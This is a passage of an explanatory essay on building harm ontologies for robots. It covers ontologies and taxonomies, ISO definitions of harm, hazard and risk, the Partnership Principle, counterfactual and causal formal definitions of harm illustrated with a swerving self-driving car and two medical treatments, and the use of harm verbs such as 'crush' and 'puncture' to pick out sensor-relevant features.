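# Harm ontologies for robots: from "do no harm" to system requirements

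## What a harm ontology is and what it is meant to connect

A harm ontology is an explicit, machine-readable account of the harms people can suffer and the objects, attributes and conditions that cause them. Some robot ethicists want one because the principle they would start from, "do no harm", does not specify any object, sensor reading or threshold for an engineer to work with. Someone designing a robot for a hospital ward or a family kitchen needs specific requirements, such as a limit in newtons on the force with which a gripper may close on a hand.

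In systems engineering, a requirement turns the user's view of what a system should do into a technical view of a solution, and the finished set of requirements must be measurable. This definition appears in SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, which takes it from a 2015 international standard. "Do no harm" does not meet the second condition, because no test can show whether a system passes or fails it. *Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) proposes harm ontologies as the way to connect "do no harm" to measurable requirements.

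A harm ontology is meant to connect "do no harm" to system requirements, but there are problems at both ends. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that there is no agreed list of harms and that writers who invoke harm rarely define it precisely. Lists do exist, but *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos) finds them too general for people in a particular sector to put into practice.

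### Ontologies, taxonomies and knowledge graphs

Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists. In computing the word means something narrower, which *Knowledge Graphs and Machine Learning in biased C4I applications* (2021) puts in the usual way: a formal and explicit specification of a shared conceptualization. Its working parts are classes (the kinds of thing in a domain), relations between them, and axioms, which are general statements that constrain both. Three lines are enough to show each part:

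- Class: a kettle is a kind of container.
- Relation: a container can hold a liquid.
- Axiom: any container that holds a liquid hot enough to scald is a scald hazard.

Suppose a robot's camera and thermometer show that the kettle on the counter holds water at 95°C, and a threshold has been set for what counts as hot enough to scald. A reasoner, a program that derives the logical consequences of such statements, will conclude that the kettle is a scald hazard, although nobody entered that fact. It will also catch some mistakes. If the axioms rule out anything being both a solid and a liquid, and someone enters a solid as the liquid in the kettle, the reasoner will report a contradiction.

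A taxonomy does less than an ontology. *OntoURL* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models handle ontologies, describes a taxonomy as a tree of "is a" links that is good for sorting but carries little meaning. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025), a framework for testing the physical safety of language models that plan for robots, contains a typical one. It sorts household dangers by who or what suffers (a human, an animal or the robot itself) and then by type. The human branch has seven entries, including electrical shock, slipping, falling objects and poisoning. The entry for electrical shock has a gloss about using electricity unsafely, for example with wet hands. A person can tell from this what to look for, but the entry includes no relation between water, skin and current that a robot could check against a scene. The entries also mix sources of harm ("slip hazard") with outcomes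 ("sharp object injury"). This matters little in a list for sorting test scenarios, but it would be a serious problem in a system that has to reason from one to the other.

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, with things as nodes and relations as labelled links. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes statements that a single link can record from general statements that need an ontology or a set of rules. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is the first kind, while "All capitals are cities" is the second because it covers every capital, including any the graph doesn't record. From these two statements, a program can derive that Santiago is a city.

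*Mutual Understanding between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a robot with the same division of labour. The robot patrols a building and looks for breaches of health and safety rules. It maps its surroundings, corrects doubtful object labels with background knowledge (fire extinguishers usually hang on walls), builds a graph of the scene and adds facts such as "paper is flammable". It then applies rules to the graph. Paper is as flammable in a drawer as on a heater, so the robot needs a rule about flammable things and sources of heat to distinguish the two scenes.

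In practice, the terms "ontology" and "knowledge graph" overlap. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a knowledge graph is contested, a knowledge graph can contain one or more ontologies, and the best-known harm ontology project takes the form of a knowledge graph. An ontology is distinguished by its general statements, which support inference. The definition also requires an ontology to be shared, which is harder to achieve, since a harm ontology can be formal and explicit long before anyone outside the project agrees with it. Even medicine has rival schemes for disease that differ in focus and structure, as *OntoURL* points out.

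### Six terms

| Term | Meaning | With a kettle in a family kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to a person's health; on wider definitions, also to their property, feelings or standing | A scald |
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | The boiling water |
| Vulnerability | A feature of a person that leaves them open to a given kind of harm | Skin that scalds and, in a toddler, no sense of the danger |
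| Exposure | The circumstance in which a hazard can reach someone vulnerable to it | The toddler stands within reach of the cord |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | How likely the toddler is to pull the kettle down, taken with how bad the burn would be |
| Requirement | A statement of what a system must do or sense, precise enough to test | The robot shall leave no vessel of liquid above a stated temperature within a stated distance of the counter's edge |

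The definitions of harm, hazard and risk follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write safety standards, and exposure corresponds to what the guide calls a hazardous situation. The guide further divides probability into exposure, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting that harm. The British product-safety regulator OPSS also includes the population at risk in its account of risk analysis, so an analyst has to say who might get hurt as well as how. According to Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), standards writers often name a hazard after the harm they expect from it, as in "crushing hazard" or "cutting hazard".

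Engineers and robot ethicists define vulnerability differently. ISO/IEC define a vulnerable consumer as one at greater risk because of, for example, age or a physical limitation. In *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, Greenberg and Marble define vulnerability as the state in which a person is subject to physical, psychological or financial harm, and they object to replacing it with risk. They suspect that engineers do so because risk can be expressed in probabilities and vulnerability feels vague. But a robot that has to work out whether a kettle endangers a child needs to know what makes the child susceptible to harm from hot water. A risk figure doesn't include that information, so a harm ontology gives vulnerability its own entry.

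The second mismatch is in what counts as success. The ISO/IEC guide aims at tolerable risk, the level people accept in a given context based on society's current values, and it warns that "safe" never means protected from every hazard. "Do no harm" makes no allowance for tolerable risk. A person therefore has to decide what level of risk to tolerate when turning the principle into a requirement, because even careful modelling cannot settle that choice.

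### From Asimov's First Law to moral-scene assessment

The project began with the opening clause of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, "A robot may not injure a human being." The rest of the law forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, grants that Asimov wrote the laws for narrative effect but takes the opening clause as a practical place to start. To obey it, a robot must know what counts as a human being, how a human can get hurt, and which things can cause the injury. The robot has to perceive these things before it can make ethical decisions about them, and Greenberg observed that the software then used to label images took no account of moral concerns. It could label a knife and a person, but nothing connected the two labels.

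Greenberg's proposal, moral-scene assessment, would supply the connection in stages. The machine first identifies the minds in a scene, meaning the things that can suffer. It then classifies objects by whether they endanger those minds or offer them something useful. Next, it adopts a manner of interaction suited to each entity. It uses an ontology only after these steps, as the body of knowledge with which it reasons about possible injuries and insults. Greenberg calls the result a "protoconscience", which is a grand word for a system that detects hazards and identifies whom they threaten, though the modest prefix is fair.

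Alvarez, Berge and colleagues took the First Law more literally in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*. To find out what difficulties an implementation would meet, they simulated an agent that looks after an accident-prone human and is bound by the whole law, including the inaction clause.

The philosophy came from a different line of work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* (2020), Rieder, Hutler and Mathews argued that writers on machine ethics spent too much effort on imaginary machines with human-level autonomy and too little on the semi-autonomous ones already in use. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023), which the three wrote with Greenberg and the engineer David Handelman, compares a semi-autonomous robot to a search-and-rescue dog. A handler can train the dog to follow a proxy, such as going to children before adults,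 but nobody expects it to weigh one survivor's life expectancy against another's. The paper argues that robots likewise need rules suited to their abilities.

### Why start with nonmaleficence

They choose the principle of nonmaleficence, which says that an agent should avoid directly causing harm to humans, and to other relevant creatures, within a specified scope of responsibility. The principle forbids sacrificing one person for others, even when killing one would save five. It also puts more weight on causing harm than on allowing it. Hutler and colleagues describe a surgeon deciding whether to attempt a risky operation that might save a limb. Beneficence, the duty to help, favors operating, while nonmaleficence weighs against it. Asimov's clause about inaction blurs the two duties, and Greenberg kept them separate by working from the opening clause alone.

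*Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* notes that doctors treat "first do no harm" as prior to the other principles of medical ethics, although the phrase is not in the Hippocratic Oath, whose wording is closer to "abstain from doing harm". When a patient in minor pain asks for a massive dose of morphine, for example, avoiding harm takes priority over respecting the patient's wishes. Hutler and colleagues call nonmaleficence a floor under acceptable conduct. Other principles apply on top of it, and one of them may matter more in a given case.

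The paper introduces the Partnership Principle to extend that floor to machines. Before giving an autonomous robot a share in a task, a person must know, or have good reason to believe, that the robot will stay within the moral, ethical and legal duties that bind that person. Clinicians are bound by nonmaleficence, so if a task could cause a patient morally significant harm, they may hand it to a robot only when the robot will not breach that duty. The paper concludes that designers must build healthcare robots to respect nonmaleficence.

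The practical reason for the Partnership Principle is that partners who follow different rules misjudge each other. Hutler and colleagues adapt Kant's story of the murderer at the door to warn that people who share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different rules. A servant lies to protect the householder, telling the murderer that nobody is home. But the householder has heard the murderer coming, slips out the back, and is caught there. The moral reason is that people should not escape a duty by delegating the work to something that doesn't have that duty.

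The paper does not present the principle as an axiom. If a man's robot vacuum cleaner bumps a neighbour's toe, he has hardly broken his duty not to kick her, because so little is at stake. If his self-driving car runs over her foot, in the paper's view he is morally responsible unless he could reasonably believe that the car followed the principles that would govern his own driving. The paper concedes that this standard may be very demanding, and adds that American law had not settled whether the driver or the manufacturer pays. It also reserves ethically complex tasks for trained people.

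The argument gives too little attention to one gap. The Partnership Principle constrains what a robot does, so a robot can comply without representing harm at all. For example, an arm can be built too weak to bruise anyone, and the ISO/IEC guide puts such inherently safe design ahead of guards and warnings. The case for an onboard ontology therefore has to rest on robots that need enough strength to be dangerous and work in places where nobody can list the dangers in advance. A home is such a place, and according to the same guide, risks are harder to control there than in a workplace.

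### Four challenges

Hutler and colleagues name four kinds of difficulty in building a robot that follows the principle "do no harm". The conceptual difficulty is defining the robot's sphere of responsibility, the set of harms it should avoid or prevent given its task and abilities.

The technical challenge is building the harm ontology. Designers have to catalogue the harms that humans are vulnerable to and for which the robot may be responsible. They then have to identify which features of objects and people matter, and how those features relate, so that the robot can predict where harm might come from. Many physical effects, such as a bumped toe, do not belong in the catalogue, but a supermarket cleaning robot knocking away an elderly shopper's cane belongs there. The proposal also includes non-physical harms, whether financial, emotional or reputational, and even the loss a group feels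 when something it values is damaged. This is much broader than the ISO/IEC definition, and it is much less clear what a sensor would need to detect.

The moral challenge that Hutler and colleagues describe is to tell which harms count in a given context. They are inconsistent about this when they discuss a surgical robot, which has to cut. They first call the incision an acceptable harm, but a few lines later they say the robot must recognise that the incision is not a harm, though a flawed one is. These statements imply two different designs. In the first, the ontology lists every cut as a harm and a separate rule permits this one. In the second, whether something is a harm depends on the task, so the ontology has to contain surgery. The first seems easier to inspect, since a reviewer can find the permission in one place.

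The political challenge concerns trade-offs that no design team has the authority to settle, such as how much privacy to give up for a robot that recognises faces. The paper leaves these to democratic institutions. The wish for robots that can also explain their actions makes all four challenges harder. A physiotherapy robot that stops short of breaking a patient's bone should be able to report, at least to a technician, which harm it was avoiding. To do that, it needs a stored representation of the harm.

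### The steps from principle to requirement

1. Define harming, so that the question whether an action harmed someone has an answer.
2. Find the features to track. Jebari and Greenberg get them from thick harm verbs, words like "crush" or "poison" that describe how something happens and condemn it in the same breath. The product is a feature specification: the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that mark one kind of harm.
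3. Link those features to hazards, and hazards to the people vulnerable to them.
4. Attach numbers, so that "crush" becomes a limit on force, pressure or speed.
5. Write the requirements, with their exceptions. The surgeon's incision needs one.
6. Equip the robot to perceive the listed features and to choose its actions in the light of them.

Designers also work backwards from what the robot can sense. If its sensors can't distinguish a hot kettle from a cold one, the designers must add a sensor, use another sign of heat such as visible steam, or remove kettles from the robot's tasks.

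## Defining when an action harms someone

A harm ontology contains statements of the form "x harms y", and a reasoner cannot use them until someone specifies what makes them true. The most widely discussed truth condition is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms you if you end up worse off than you would have been without it.

In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) defines an event as overall harmful for someone if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone, and the closest one is the world most like ours in which the event does not occur. Suppose a care robot's arm knocks a man over and he breaks his wrist. In the closest world where the arm stays still, he does not fall, so the blow harmed him.

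The account is attractive to engineers because it compares two outcomes and needs no list of states that are bad in themselves. Its main rival, the causal account, defines harming as causing someone to be in a bad state, so it can miss harms to people who remain well off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) point out in *Counterfactual harm* that a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is hardly a bad state.

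### Pre-emption, omission and failing to benefit

The comparison fails when one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. It also implies that a hospital robot does not harm a patient by giving a fatal dose if a second faulty machine, which never touched the patient, would have given one moments later.

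Omissions raise a different difficulty. Hutler and colleagues describe a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from the incision. They hold that the robot causes the resulting infection, rather than merely allowing it, because it took on the task and left it unfinished. The counterfactual comparison gives the same result, since the patient would have been better off had the robot removed the sponge.

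But the same comparison also implies that Batman harms Robin in Bradley's second example. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then keeps them after the Joker talks him out of the gift. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but Bradley finds it implausible that Batman harmed him, since Batman only failed to benefit him. This is the more serious of the two problems for robots. At any moment, there are many things a household robot isn't doing that would please somebody, and if each omission counted as a harm, no robot could obey "do no harm".

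### Bradley's conclusion and the replies to it

Bradley concluded in 2012 that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should replace it with better-behaved notions. Others share some of his pessimism. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* judges that the counterfactual and causal accounts are probably both false.

Hanna defends the counterfactual account. He answers the pre-emption problem by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it hurts, and because it is one of a group of events that together deprive Batman of the rest of his life. It need not be overall harmful, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway. Bradley himself grants that Batman, knowing he would die either way, would have little reason to care which killed him. That seems right, but an accident investigator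 needs to know what actually killed Batman. Membership of the group doesn't identify the cause, because Hanna puts the cannonball in the group too.

Unlike Bradley, Hanna accepts that Batman harms Robin, though only a little, by changing his mind about the golf clubs. Hanna's reason is that the Joker harms Robin by getting Batman to change his mind, and Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin. Hanna denies that this makes every failure to do a favour a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never occurred to him, and Robin has no Batmobile there either. Anyone who thinks losing the golf clubs is too trivial to count as harm can add a minimum loss to the definition.

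A case from Alastair Norcross is harder for Hanna to handle. Bobby Knight, in a rage, chokes a philosopher. Without his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered the philosopher, so the counterfactual account classes the choking as a benefit. Hanna fixes this by comparing a free act with the closest world where the agent performs no act of that type. The agent's most basic intention, which here is to hurt, determines the type. This fix doesn't carry over easily to robots, which may have no intentions. Without it, a manufacturer could make a bruising grip count as a benefit by giving the robot a bone-breaking grip as its fallback.

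De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails. She traces both problems to the unstated assumptions about well-being that people use to judge harm, which the account cannot accommodate. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, keeps the counterfactual comparison but gives priority to "relevant alternatives", the acts that bear directly on the practical question a situation raises. Hanna, de Villiers-Botha and Thieme disagree about a good deal, but each brings in something beyond what would have happened otherwise, and a programmer would have to specify it by hand.

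### A causal definition with a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm by combining a formal theory of causation with an explicit default utility, a level of well-being against which to measure what happened to the person. The definition applies to a causal utility model, M = ((U, V, R), F, u, d), together with a context c.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
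| U | The exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model |
| V | The endogenous variables, whose values the model works out. One of them is O, the outcome for the person |
| R | The range of each variable, meaning the values it can take |
| F | The structural equations, one for each endogenous variable, which give its value from the values of the others |
| u | The utility function, which gives each value of O a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) |
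| d | The default utility, also a number from 0 to 1 |
| c | The context, one assignment of values to everything in U. The equations contain no loops, so c settles every other value |

The definition of causation is contrastive: it concerns one action rather than another causing one outcome rather than another. Let X be the variable (or set of variables) for the action, x the action the agent took and x′ an alternative. Let o be the actual outcome and o′ a different one. Then X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

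- **AC1.** X = x and O = o are both true in M with context c.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of endogenous variables such that, if X had been x′ while everything in W kept its actual value, O would have been o′.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that it contains no variable that one could drop without losing the causal claim.

If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary "but for" test, which requires that the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The freedom to choose W solves Batman's case. The model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, which can happen only if his heart is still beating. In fact the cannonball doesn't kill him. If we hold that variable fixed at its actual value and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

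Harm then takes two conditions. The action X = x harms the person if, for some alternative x′:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- **H2.** There is an outcome o′ such that X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action strictly harms the person if, in addition:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with nothing held fixed.

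Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin by withholding the golf clubs. Nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect them, so the default is his utility without clubs, and he has not fallen below it. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought Robin, his caddy, a new set every season, the default would be higher and withholding the clubs would harm him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not one in a country where nobody expects tips. The forgotten sponge also counts as a harm, provided the default is that surgeons leave nothing inside their patients.

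H2 is there because the default may be unattainable. If surgery can only bring temporary relief, a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of full health, but it would be odd to call that a harm when no available action would have produced a better outcome.

The default settles these cases only because the modeller has already decided what each person could expect. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, which they consider a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia can trace their disagreement to the choice of default. That is useful in a courtroom, where two sides can argue over the choice, but a robot needs a default before it acts.

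### Bob and the safety fence

The paper's main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system's built-in standard gives the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond to an alert, but the car would hit the stationary one in eight. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured, though much less severely than he would have been if it had driven on.

The context puts the obstacle in the road, and the equations are:

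- Swerve = 1 if there is an obstacle, otherwise 0.
- HitFence = Swerve.
- HitCar = 1 if there is an obstacle and HitFence = 0, otherwise 0.
- O is "unhurt" if HitFence and HitCar are both 0, "hurt" if HitFence = 1, and "badly hurt" if HitCar = 1.

For the utilities, take some invented numbers: 1 for unhurt, 0.6 for hurt and 0.1 for badly hurt.

In the actual case, Swerve = 1 and HitCar = 0. If W contains only HitCar, and we hold HitCar at 0 while setting Swerve to 0, the car hits nothing and Bob is unhurt. So swerving rather than driving on caused Bob to be hurt rather than unhurt, and since 0.6 is less than 1, H2 holds. Whether swerving harmed Bob now depends on H1.

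Suppose a passenger can expect to arrive unhurt, so d = 1. Then 0.6 < 1, H1 holds, and the car harmed Bob. Now suppose the default is what Bob faced once the obstacle appeared, a bad crash, so d = 0.1. Then 0.6 is above the default, H1 fails, and the car did not harm him. The equations, the injury and the utilities are the same in both calculations.

Beckers and colleagues defend a similarly low default elsewhere, though the manufacturer's may look like special pleading. In their example, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. They think it reasonable to set the default at drowning, because surviving is presumably all that matters to Betty at that moment.

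H3 raises another dispute. With d = 1, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because driving on would have left him badly hurt, and 0.6 is not less than or equal to 0.1. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that the alternative was worse. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him, and he would have steered around the obstacle through the oncoming lane. If the model includes that third option and Bob is right about his driving, then o″ is "unhurt" and the harm is strict. The verdict thus depends partly on the manufacturer's own decision about which options the car would have. Bobby Knight's case has the same flaw, except that a rage rather than a design decision limits the options.

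To show that the swerve caused the injury, the modeller has to consider a car that drives straight at an obstacle and doesn't hit it, which is a questionable step. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg deny that any harm occurs in a case that Beckers and colleagues regard as essentially the same as this one.

### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. Their formula, for outcomes that take separate values, is:

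h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances (no longer an action), y the outcome and U the person's utility. The default action is ā, Yā is the outcome it would have produced, and the sum runs over every possible value y* of that outcome. The sum is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, with each outcome weighted by how likely it would have been, given what did happen. Outcomes that would have left the person no better off contribute zero.

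Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn their own definition into a number as well. For a given alternative, the amount of harm is max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)), which is the gap between the actual utility and either the default or the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest gap counts. Applied to Bob, the two measures give these results:

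| Measure | Baseline | Harm to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility 1 | 0.4 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Default utility 0.1 | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: drive on | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: alert Bob, who avoids the crash | 0.4 |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm only | Default action: drive on, leaving out the swerve's effect on the collision | 0.4 |

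The last row uses a second version of the Richens measure, which is meant to handle pre-emption by counting only the effects along chosen causal paths.

The two groups also disagree about the example that opens the Richens paper. Half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients recover, yet according to Richens and colleagues doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Their measure explains this preference when the default action is "no treatment". Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Half of the 20% whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients.

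Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They set the default utility at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived under Treatment 2, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and they count all of these deaths as harm, even if the disease would have killed the patient later. They object that the rival figures imply a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that Treatment 1 is merely less beneficial than Treatment 2 for some patients, and that in medicine a drug's harms are ordinarily reported relative to a placebo.

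Each set of figures is correct for a different question. Someone writing the leaflet for Treatment 1 wants to know whether it kills people who would otherwise have lived. A patient's family may want to know whether the hospital should have chosen the other treatment. Richens and colleagues allow for both questions by letting the default vary. If guidelines require Treatment 1, that is the default, so a doctor who gives nothing does harm. The default for a passer-by with no duty to the patient is doing nothing, so a passer-by who does nothing does no harm.

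Their best counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues is a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to him but doesn't. One enemy sharpshooter will fire only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another only if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so under that definition the officer harmed the soldier. The same step that resolved the Batman case gives the wrong answer here. The path-based measure avoids this result if the modeller picks suitable paths, but, as Beckers and colleagues complain, the modeller can then tailor the verdict.

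Putting a number on harm also lets designers weigh it against benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent should be. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Here, a patient is harmed if they would have improved more without the drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug, which researchers cannot observe in any trial.

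### Adding up harm across people

The obvious way to extend such a measure to a population is to multiply each person's possible harm by its probability and add up the results. This does better than adding up utilities on a famous problem in which five patients will die without transplants and a healthy man called Billy is walking past the hospital. Maximising expected utility favours killing Billy for his organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, then taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody, so minimising expected harm favours leaving him alone, as does the principle of nonmaleficence.

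Adding up the harm to each person can still mislead. Beckers and colleagues give the example of two policies in a population of 100,000, each of which causes one unit of harm to 1,000 people. Under the first policy, chance decides who suffers. Under the second, all 1,000 victims belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. Most people would feel quite differently about the two policies, even though each causes 1,000 units of harm in total.

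Their remedy is to penalise policies that single out certain groups, which the modeller lists in advance. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a margin β, the policy's total increases by α. Suppose the group in the example has 2,000 members. Its average harm is then 0.5 units, compared with 0.01 for the population, so with β = 0.1 the second policy receives the penalty. Unlisted groups get no protection, but the modeller can protect individuals by listing every set of up to, say, five people.

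A related problem is that people don't judge risks by expected harm alone. A policy that is certain to harm one person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same injury, yet people find it more troubling to single out a victim. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow a weighting function that raises or lowers each probability before the harms are summed. They use this to explain why people are alarmed by a one-in-a-million chance of death from a poisonous gas but tolerate the same chance on a drive to buy headache pills, where they treat the familiar risk as if it were zero.

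People plausibly do discount familiar risks, but I would not build that discount into a robot without a separate argument. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five of them can be expected to die, whether or not the risk is familiar. Beckers and colleagues suspect that some of the discounting reflects a real preference for being able to drive when one likes, and they leave policy-makers to decide how much weight that preference deserves.

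### The surgeon's incision

Hutler and colleagues call a surgical incision both an acceptable harm and no harm. Hanna's distinction between pro tanto and overall harm helps reconcile these descriptions. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive, but beneficial overall because it saves a life. The incision is then a local harm within an operation that does no harm overall.

The causal definition can express both descriptions. Suppose no gentler operation is available, and the utilities are 1 for full health, 0.9 for recovery from a clean operation, 0.5 for survival with a nicked artery and 0 for death without surgery.

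| What the robot does | Utility | Default 1: full health | Default 0.9: a competent operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clean incision | 0.9 | Harm, but not strict harm | No harm |
| Nicks an artery | 0.5 | Strict harm | Strict harm |

If the default is full health, the clean incision is a harm, because the patient would be better off without the cut and with the organ still repaired. It is not a strict harm, because without the cut the organ would not have been repaired and the patient would have died. This fits "acceptable harm". If the default is a competent operation, only the flawed cut is a harm, which fits the other description. Setting the default at the patient's prospects without surgery would be a mistake, because then even the nicked artery would not be a harm.

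The higher default is better for an ontology. Hanna observes that the invasiveness of surgery is a reason to develop and use equally effective but less invasive treatments. A surgical robot that records a clean incision as harmless has no such reason to make a shorter one. If it records every cut as a local harm and evaluates the operation separately, it can operate and still limit its cutting.

### What a designer must supply

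None of these definitions can run until a designer has supplied a causal model, a set of utilities and a default.

The causal model has to contain the right variables, the values each can take and the equations that connect them. Statistics about outcomes can't replace it, as the example of two treatments with identical recovery rates shows. More generally, Richens and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, any objective that scores an agent only on its action, the circumstances and the outcome will lead the agent to do needless harm after some change in the environment. This holds even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The model also has to be small, because deciding whether an action harmed someone under Beckers and colleagues' definition is likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. They expect practical models to have few variables with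 few values, but Richens and colleagues object that even their simple drug model is not that limited, because the dose can vary continuously.

Anyone who defines harm using utilities must decide whose preferences count. Beckers and colleagues normally use those of the person affected, but they allow exceptions. For example, one might use the parent's utilities to judge whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream. A robot in a family home will often have to decide whose utilities to use.

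The default is the hardest of the three to supply, because it depends on what people may reasonably expect of this robot in this situation. Hutler and colleagues describe an eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs. People cannot expect it to prevent a fall on the second floor, but they may expect it to call an ambulance if it can perceive the fall. Beckers and colleagues note that the default should in general be a function that gives a value for each context, although a single number is enough for their examples. A robot that moves between rooms and tasks would need the whole function, which someone would have to write before the robot was switched on.

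## Reading sensor-relevant features out of harm verbs

A causal model of harm needs variables, which the designer must choose because the definitions of harm don't specify them. For a robot that hands people scissors, the variables might include the sharpness of the blades, the direction they point and the position of the other person's hand. A designer could write such a list from memory but would struggle to tell what was missing. Jebari and Greenberg start instead from English verbs for particular ways of hurting someone, such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Anyone who uses these verbs correctly knows a good deal about what each injury involves, and an analyst can turn that knowledge into a list of features for the robot to track.

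### Thick concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that thin words such as "bad" and "wrong" evaluate something but describe little of it, while thick words such as "selfish" and "cruel" both evaluate and describe. An act is selfish only if the agent gives herself some priority over other people, and many bad acts don't involve that. Williams called thick concepts "guided by the world", since whether an act is selfish depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", since someone often has a reason to do something about a selfish act.

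A robot designer needs both the facts that make a word apply, which are candidates for sensing, and the evaluation, which explains why the robot should respond to those facts. "Harm" itself gives almost no help with sensing. Merriam-Webster's *Synonyms of harm* distinguishes it from "injure" and "hurt" by emphasis. For instance, "harm" often stresses pain, suffering or loss, which a camera cannot detect. "Puncture" is more useful because it implies a pointed object, a surface and a hole.

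Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning or only something speakers usually convey by using it. For many harm verbs, the second view is more plausible. Nobody objects when a cook crushes garlic or a tailor punctures cloth, but "crush" becomes an accusation when someone's hand is crushed. A feature specification therefore has to record who or what is acted on as well as the mechanism.

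### Verbs that specify a mechanism

Linguists have generally held that causative verbs, which describe bringing about a change, specify the result but not how it came about. Martin, Rose and Nichols argue in *Burning facts* that this is true of only some of them. Overwatering, fungus and cold drafts can all kill a plant, but only things like direct sunlight, scalding water or a hot radiator can burn it. The paper calls "kill" and "destroy" thin causatives, and calls "burn", "melt", "break" and "bury" thick causatives because they carry information about how the change happens.

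This sense of "thick" differs from Williams's, since "melt" specifies a mechanism without any evaluation. "Abuse" expresses condemnation but leaves the mechanism open. To be useful to a robot, a harm verb needs to specify a mechanism and, at least when the victim is a person, include an evaluation.

One test Martin and colleagues discuss puts an absence in subject position. "The lack of sunscreen caused Jane's skin to burn" is natural, but "The lack of sunscreen burned Jane's skin" is odd, whereas "The lack of water killed my plants" is fine. On their account, "burn" requires its subject to affect the skin by heat, radiation or the like, and an absence cannot transmit energy. The test works only for physical senses, because a lack of discipline can "burn" a football team, so an analyst has to set figurative uses aside first.

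"The lack of a guard crushed his hand" is odd in the same way, and so is the version with "punctured". Both verbs therefore seem to specify a mechanism.

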